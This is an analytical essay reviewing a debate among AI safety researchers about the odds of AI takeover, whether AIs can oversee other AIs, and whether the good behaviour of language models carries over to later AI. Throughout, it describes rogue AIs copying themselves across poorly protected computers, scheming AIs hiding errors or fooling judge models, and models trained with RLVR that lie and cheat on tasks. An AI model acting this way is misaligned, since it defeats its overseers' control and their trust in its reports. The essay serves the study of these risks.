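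Belrose answered that the 1% estimate excludes "misuse-flavored failure modes", so this argument was outside its scope. That makes the estimate narrower than it first appears, but it doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because most of the people on his list don't want a catastrophe. Byrnes told Noosphere89 that if someone ignores good practice and accidentally creates an AI that kills everyone, this is a catastrophic accident and not misuse.

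Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that control fails for technical reasons, and that this always leads to a takeover. Suppose also that if the technical solution works, there is a 5% chance of a takeover because somebody doesn't use it. The total is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, or 5.95%

If deliberate misuse accounts for two of those five percentage points, the total without it is still 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03, or 3.97%. A takeover might not kill everyone, so the chance of extinction could be lower than either figure. But to bring the estimate back down to 1%, Pope and Belrose would need an argument about people's behaviour as well as one about technology.

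Noosphere89 argued that companies have a financial reason to keep their AIs under control, since a company earns nothing from an AI that escapes and may be ruined by it. That incentive should make large companies more careful, but it won't do much to restrain people who want AI to replace us or who think the danger is imaginary. Byrnes also expects the number of people able to build a dangerous AI to keep growing as algorithms improve.

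### Have good people kept bad people under control?

On takeover, Belrose mainly replied that history is strong evidence that good AIs will be able to control rogue ones. Belrose found the evidence mixed on whether attack or defence has the advantage, but weakly expected defence to have it, mainly because power would become more centralised.

Several readers thought the historical record was much worse than this. One cited the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans. Another cited the conquistadors and the times the world came close to nuclear war, and put the odds of AI going badly at roughly 50/50. Belrose preferred an estimate close to what human history suggests, which is a far below 50% chance that any one actor causes doom.

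Humanity survived all of these events, so they don't refute a low estimate of the chance of extinction. They do count against the claim that good people reliably contain bad ones, since nobody protected the victims. Even if history supports an estimate far below 50%, it doesn't establish one as low as 1%.

The analogy also assumes that the two sides have similar abilities. Criminals and tyrants have never been much cleverer than everyone else put together, and they have needed other people's help. One reader remarked that no human could suddenly start designing nanotechnology in their head. A rogue AI might not need to be that clever. If it could hack as well as the best humans, it could copy itself onto many poorly protected computers. Good AIs could match these advantages if they were as capable as the rogue ones and had more computing power, which is presumably what Belrose has in mind.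 Centralised power would help with this but leave everyone else dependent on whoever held it.

Defenders also have to succeed repeatedly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hundred rogue AIs appear and defenders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Defenders who learned from early attempts would do better, provided those attempts were small enough to survive.

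### Can each generation of AI oversee the next?

Belrose's argument depends on AIs being actually good, since an AI that behaves only because people are watching it might side with a rogue AI. Ryan Greenblatt objects to having each generation of AI oversee the next on the grounds that containing an AI is not the same as aligning it, and his objection applies here too.

Greenblatt is fairly hopeful about AIs of roughly human ability. They would be fast, cheap and easy to copy, and people could use them to speed up safety research before anyone built something much smarter. But Greenblatt thinks running huge numbers of them at high speed would itself carry a substantial risk of catastrophe, perhaps 15%, if developers carried on as expected. An estimate below 1% seemed too optimistic to Greenblatt without a better account of how people will handle superhuman AI.

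The amount of research might also be enormous. Greenblatt imagined that the 300 best safety researchers could need 500 years to ensure the safety of AIs one step smarter than humans. That is 150,000 years of work, so finishing it in two years would take 75,000 AIs as capable as those researchers, working at human speed. It would take longer if some of the work depended on earlier results. Greenblatt was still somewhat optimistic, as long as people could delay the next step by one to three years at the critical point.

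Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, pointed out that other AIs would meanwhile be working on making AI more capable. If safety and capabilities research speed up equally, the safety researchers are no closer to finishing first. Greenblatt replied that they could still finish first if a lasting solution to alignment takes less work than building an uncontrollable AI. We can't learn from human history whether it does, because people have never had to align minds more capable than their own.

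## Does the good behaviour of language models tell us about later AI?

Language models are the closest thing anyone has had to practice at aligning a capable mind, and so far they mostly behave well. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes finds it implausible that current models' niceness is just a front for scheming, and he counts it as some reason to feel good about those models. But he doubts that it tells us much about later AI.

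### When does evidence carry over?

In 2023, Byrnes said that evidence from LLMs would be "worthless" if the most powerful AI turns out to be brain-like. He compared using it to judging belief propagation, a method for computing probabilities across linked variables, by the properties of A* search, a method for finding the shortest route. Both are AI methods but have almost nothing else in common. Belrose saw no reason why the differences between LLMs and brains should matter for safety.

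Byrnes's comparison with A* and belief propagation goes too far. Neither algorithm learns, whereas an LLM and a brain-like AGI would both be large learning systems. Byrnes himself classes brain-like AGI as a kind of machine learning. Some findings about LLMs may hold for any large trained network.

In a separate argument, Pope used a better rule, which is that whether one system is evidence about another depends on how similar their causal structures are. Soares had compared training an AI to breeding squirrels that reproduce well, and argued that the squirrels' not using birth control is hardly evidence that much smarter squirrels wouldn't invent it. In a comment on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Pope replied that evolution isn't evidence about what machine learning will do, because the two have different causal structures and the outcomes of evolution were mostly due to details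 that machine learning lacks.

This rule also limits what Pope and Belrose can infer from LLMs. If LLMs behave well because they learned from human text, and brain-like AGI won't get its behaviour that way, their good behaviour is no evidence about brain-like AGI. It is evidence if, as Pope and Belrose believe, LLMs behave well because human values are simple and any network would easily adopt them. The same rule limits what Byrnes can infer from older RL programs, such as one that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, because a brain-like AGI would differ from those as well.

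Safety methods developed for language models may work on later AI even where the good behaviour of language models is not evidence of how later AI will behave. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting under *Foom & Doom 2*, expects most of the safety techniques he thinks about to work both on LLMs and on AI descended from MuZero, a game-playing RL program that Byrnes considers closer to brain-like AGI. Greenblatt also thinks developers could move gradually from one to the other, for example by using LLMs as components. He agreed that the two could differ greatly in how hard they are to align.

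Byrnes doubts that having weaker AIs supervise stronger ones, an important method, will carry over to later AI. Suppose an AI has spent six months working out the strategy for a new company. A weaker AI can't judge one of its decisions in isolation, because each depends on everything the stronger AI has learned along the way. Checking 0.1% of the decisions is hardly easier than redoing the whole project. And if the supervisor learns the same things, its own motives may change too.

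Soares doubts more generally that people's first theory of how AIs think will still hold for superhuman ones. Newtonian mechanics had passed many tests and still failed at high energies. Physicists could then find a better theory, but people might not survive the failure of their first theory about superhuman AI.

The error in Newton's theory grows gradually with speed, though. At a tenth of the speed of light, an object's momentum is only about 0.5% higher than Newton's formula predicts, while at nine tenths it is about 2.3 times as high. Anyone who took careful measurements at increasing speeds would have noticed. If AI improves gradually, as Belrose expects, researchers may get similar warnings. But a scheming AI would try to hide the error, and a switch to a different learning algorithm might give researchers no warning.

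### Copying without wanting to

Byrnes argues that LLMs behave well because pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". The network outputs whatever it learns to expect in human text, without needing any desire to imitate.

Unlike language models, brains have no simple way to turn predictions of what they observe into actions. Watching someone skateboard helps a person predict sights and sounds, but skateboarding requires commands to their own muscles. Byrnes thinks people imitate each other because they want to, consciously or not. They are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

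Byrnes thinks that when an LLM copies human behaviour, it also picks up human-like desires and habits, since these underlie the behaviour. Most people who write kindly are not planning a betrayal, so an LLM that continues their writing probably isn't either. A brain-like AI without social instincts would not pick up human desires this way. If it saw a man queuing for ice cream, it would learn what he wants and what queuing leads to, but it would join the queue only if it already wanted ice cream. It could also learn that he would be upset if someone pushed in, without caring whether he was.

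Soares is less sure that an AI trained to imitate humans would acquire human motives. He imagines an AI trained on a record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts. It might learn to think like von Neumann, then use that ability to realise that it isn't human, that strange beings are trying to use it, and that it should work out what it really wants before helping them. This assumes that the AI has its own motives beneath the thoughts it copies. Byrnes rejects a similar picture from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, who often describes an LLM as an actress behind a mask. On this point Byrnes is closer to Pope and Belrose than to their other critics.

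LLMs also provide some evidence that bad rewards are harmless. If developers push an LLM too hard towards a high RLHF reward, it learns to give answers that the reward network scores too highly, and may just print "bean bean bean". This makes it less capable but no more dangerous. Byrnes replies that an LLM gets its abilities from pretraining, so too much RL ruins them, whereas a brain-like AGI would get its abilities from RL. The same mistake in the reward could then produce a competent agent with a strange goal. This holds if someone invents a much better RL algorithm than researchers have now, which Byrnes expects because he thinks the brain already runs one.

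### How much comes from pretraining?

Byrnes estimates that 99% of the explanation for an LLM's competent output is that humans would output something similar in similar circumstances. To support this, he makes up odds for an LLM asked for a hard mathematical proof. The last stage in his example is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards an LLM for results that can be checked, such as a correct proof.

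One can measure each stage's contribution in bits, where one bit doubles the chance of success:

bits = log₂(new chance ÷ old chance)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Improvement | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times | 156.1 |
| RLHF | 1% | 10 times | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 30 times | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. The difference from 99% isn't important, because pretraining's share depends on the starting chance, which is invented. With a starting chance of 10⁻²⁴⁸, the share would be 99%, and an untrained network's chance of producing a page of correct proof is probably even lower than that.

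But this also shows that counting bits is a poor way to measure what shapes a model's motives, because most of the bits go toward learning to produce words and equations at all. The two later stages supply only about 8 bits, yet they make success 300 times as likely. The same increase would take a habit from one answer in 300 to nearly all of them. So even if pretraining supplied 99% of the bits, RL could still determine whether the model is honest.

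Byrnes has a second reason for stressing pretraining, which is that later training changes the weights much less. RLHF uses far less computing power, and developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. In a common version, the score for an answer is:

score = reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ pretrained probability)

Here β sets how strong the penalty is. If RLHF raises an answer's probability from 0.5% to 50%, the logarithm of the ratio is about 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points. An answer that the pretrained model would almost never give loses much more. Because of this penalty, RLHF mostly selects among behaviours the model already has. RLVR uses more computing power, but as Byrnes understands it, most of that goes to generating attempts and relatively little to changing weights.

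Byrnes says this might stop being true if developers scale up RLVR enough, and that people should then worry more about LLMs scheming. In February 2026, a commenter told him that RL made up a growing share of LLM training, and that he should be less certain that papers based on earlier models still applied.

### Does training for results make a model less nice?

Byrnes divides an LLM's behaviour into nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into treachery if the model got the chance, and everything else, such as grumpiness and incoherence. He gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate his argument.

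Suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's behaviour is reliably nice, 2% seems nice but is treacherous, and 38% is grumpy or incoherent. RLHF removes the grumpy and incoherent behaviour. Graders can't tell the other two kinds apart, so both grow in proportion, to about 97% and 3%. The model now seems much nicer, but the ratio of reliable to treacherous behaviour is still 30 to 1. RLVR then rewards success by any means. If this makes treacherous behaviour five times as common relative to the reliable kind, the ratio falls to 6 to 1 and about 14% of behaviour is treacherous.

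Byrnes bases the last step partly on a general argument about RL and partly on reports from heavy users that "reasoning" models, which developers train with RLVR, lie and cheat more than earlier ones. These reports support a weaker conclusion than his. A model that cheats on a programming task is doing something its developers don't want, but it doesn't necessarily have a long-term plan. Anthropic and OpenAI have also admitted that some early RLVR tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and developers can fix such bugs.

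Byrnes allows for this by describing RLVR as having an exchange rate between competence gained and niceness lost. Better tasks and supervision should improve the rate. He doesn't know whether the loss can reach zero, because instrumental convergence applies even to small jobs, which an AI might do better if it secretly copied itself across the internet. RLVR can't directly reward a takeover that no model attempts in training, so the danger depends on whether a model that learns to cheat on small tasks will also take larger opportunities that never came up in training.

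In *Foom & Doom 1*, the companion post, Byrnes notes that people may worry about future LLMs for the same reasons he worries about the next kind of AI. He expects that if LLMs do become AGI, they will get there through much more RL and learning that never stops. Both would weaken the influence of human text, which he thinks is why today's models behave well. The good behaviour of today's models would then be weak evidence even about how later LLMs will behave.

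### Imitators or ruthless planners?

Byrnes turned this into a dilemma in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). An AI that can run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds good ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation. The other is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. He then argues:

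- If LLMs continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what humans have written, and someone will eventually build superintelligence in another way.
- If someone does get LLMs that far, it will be by making them consequentialists.

Byrnes argues that superintelligence will be consequentialist in both cases, and he expects this to make it ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent that. A powerful search would turn "it's good if the human is happy" into making the human happy by any means, including forcible drugging, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

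A commenter replied that RL might produce consequentialists with human-like goals, because it would start from a model trained to imitate humans. People show that this combination is possible, since they plan for the future and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and credits our evolved social instincts. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he even argues against Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could care about more than outcomes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend will use all their intelligence to be one, rather than to look for loopholes. His dilemma therefore doesn't show that a superintelligent LLM must be ruthless. Whether it would be depends on whether niceness learned by imitation can have the same effect as social instincts.

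Byrnes doubts that the good behaviour of language models can last. He imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To match what humans have done since 30,000 BC, they would have to invent new sciences without outside help. They would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, or errors would pile up, and Byrnes thinks they would have to choose by what achieves results. Over the centuries, what they learned would outweigh the effects of pretraining, including their good behaviour.

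Another commenter suggested continuing to train the model's character throughout its later learning. This looks promising on simple arithmetic. If pretraining counts as one unit of learning and each century adds another, pretraining's share of the total falls to 1% after 99 centuries. But if a tenth of every later update is character training, the share of character training never falls much below a tenth.

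Byrnes objects that character training works only because of what the model learned from human text. Developers have the model state that it will be honest, and this makes honest answers more likely because people who promise to be honest usually are. If everybody who wrote "I'm gonna be honest" had then lied, the same training would teach the model to lie. The further a model drifts from human text, the less reason developers have to expect the method to work. They could instead use a fixed copy of an earlier model as a judge, but Byrnes expects a powerful learner to find ways to fool it.

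An LLM's niceness is in the same weights that new learning changes, so further learning could erode it. People keep their innate drives however much they learn, because the drives are mostly outside the part of the brain that does the learning. This difference is a serious difficulty for AIs left alone for millennia, but a smaller one for an LLM that does a few years of research while people keep checking it. The commenter who proposed continual character training thought it more than 50% likely that such methods would produce nice AIs, but was more nervous about superintelligence. Byrnes thinks that even nice LLMs might invent the more dangerous kind of AI, unless they were also wiser and better at cooperating than people.

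### Can language models go beyond human text?

A recent mathematical proof is a hard test for the first half of the dilemma. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's LLM, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several checking programs. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks we will remember this as the moment we realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

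Few people expected it. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. So even predicting the next few months of LLM progress from the last few is unreliable, which supports Soares's caution about first theories.

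Claude had no published proof to imitate, so it is hard to maintain that LLMs can only produce what humans have already written. But Byrnes claims that they can't get *way* beyond it. He had already discounted an earlier success in automated mathematics because the AI used Lean to check its proofs. Humans did mathematics for thousands of years without such a checker, and most fields still have nothing like one.

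Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and an AI gets each one right half the time. Without checking, its chance of getting them all right is 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If it can check each step and try again, it needs about 2,000 attempts on average. Real proofs are harder, because a valid step may still lead nowhere. But an imitator with a reliable checker can clearly get much further than an imitator alone, at least in mathematics and programming. Williams allows that the ability may not extend far beyond such fields.

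It also matters whether the proof contains new ideas. Tao had said that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing types. Williams reports that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet. If it contains new mathematics, Byrnes's claim will look much weaker, although Claude had human input because Alpöge worked with it.

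Byrnes has proposed a more direct test of whether LLMs can learn new concepts. Researchers would train an LLM only on text with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, then give it some textbooks on linear algebra and ask it to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because each concept depends on earlier ones and the model would have to understand them all in the limited number of steps it takes to produce each word, without changing its weights. A critic replied that the model could write itself better and better explanations and build on those. Byrnes answered that the model wouldn't understand its own notes any better than the textbooks, whereas a person studying linear algebra can use last week's notes because their brain has changed since.

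The Riemann proof makes it more likely that the most powerful AI will descend from LLMs, as Pope and Belrose assumed, and so makes evidence from LLMs more relevant to that AI. The proof doesn't show that such an AI would stay nice, because Lean accepts a valid proof whatever the AI's motives.
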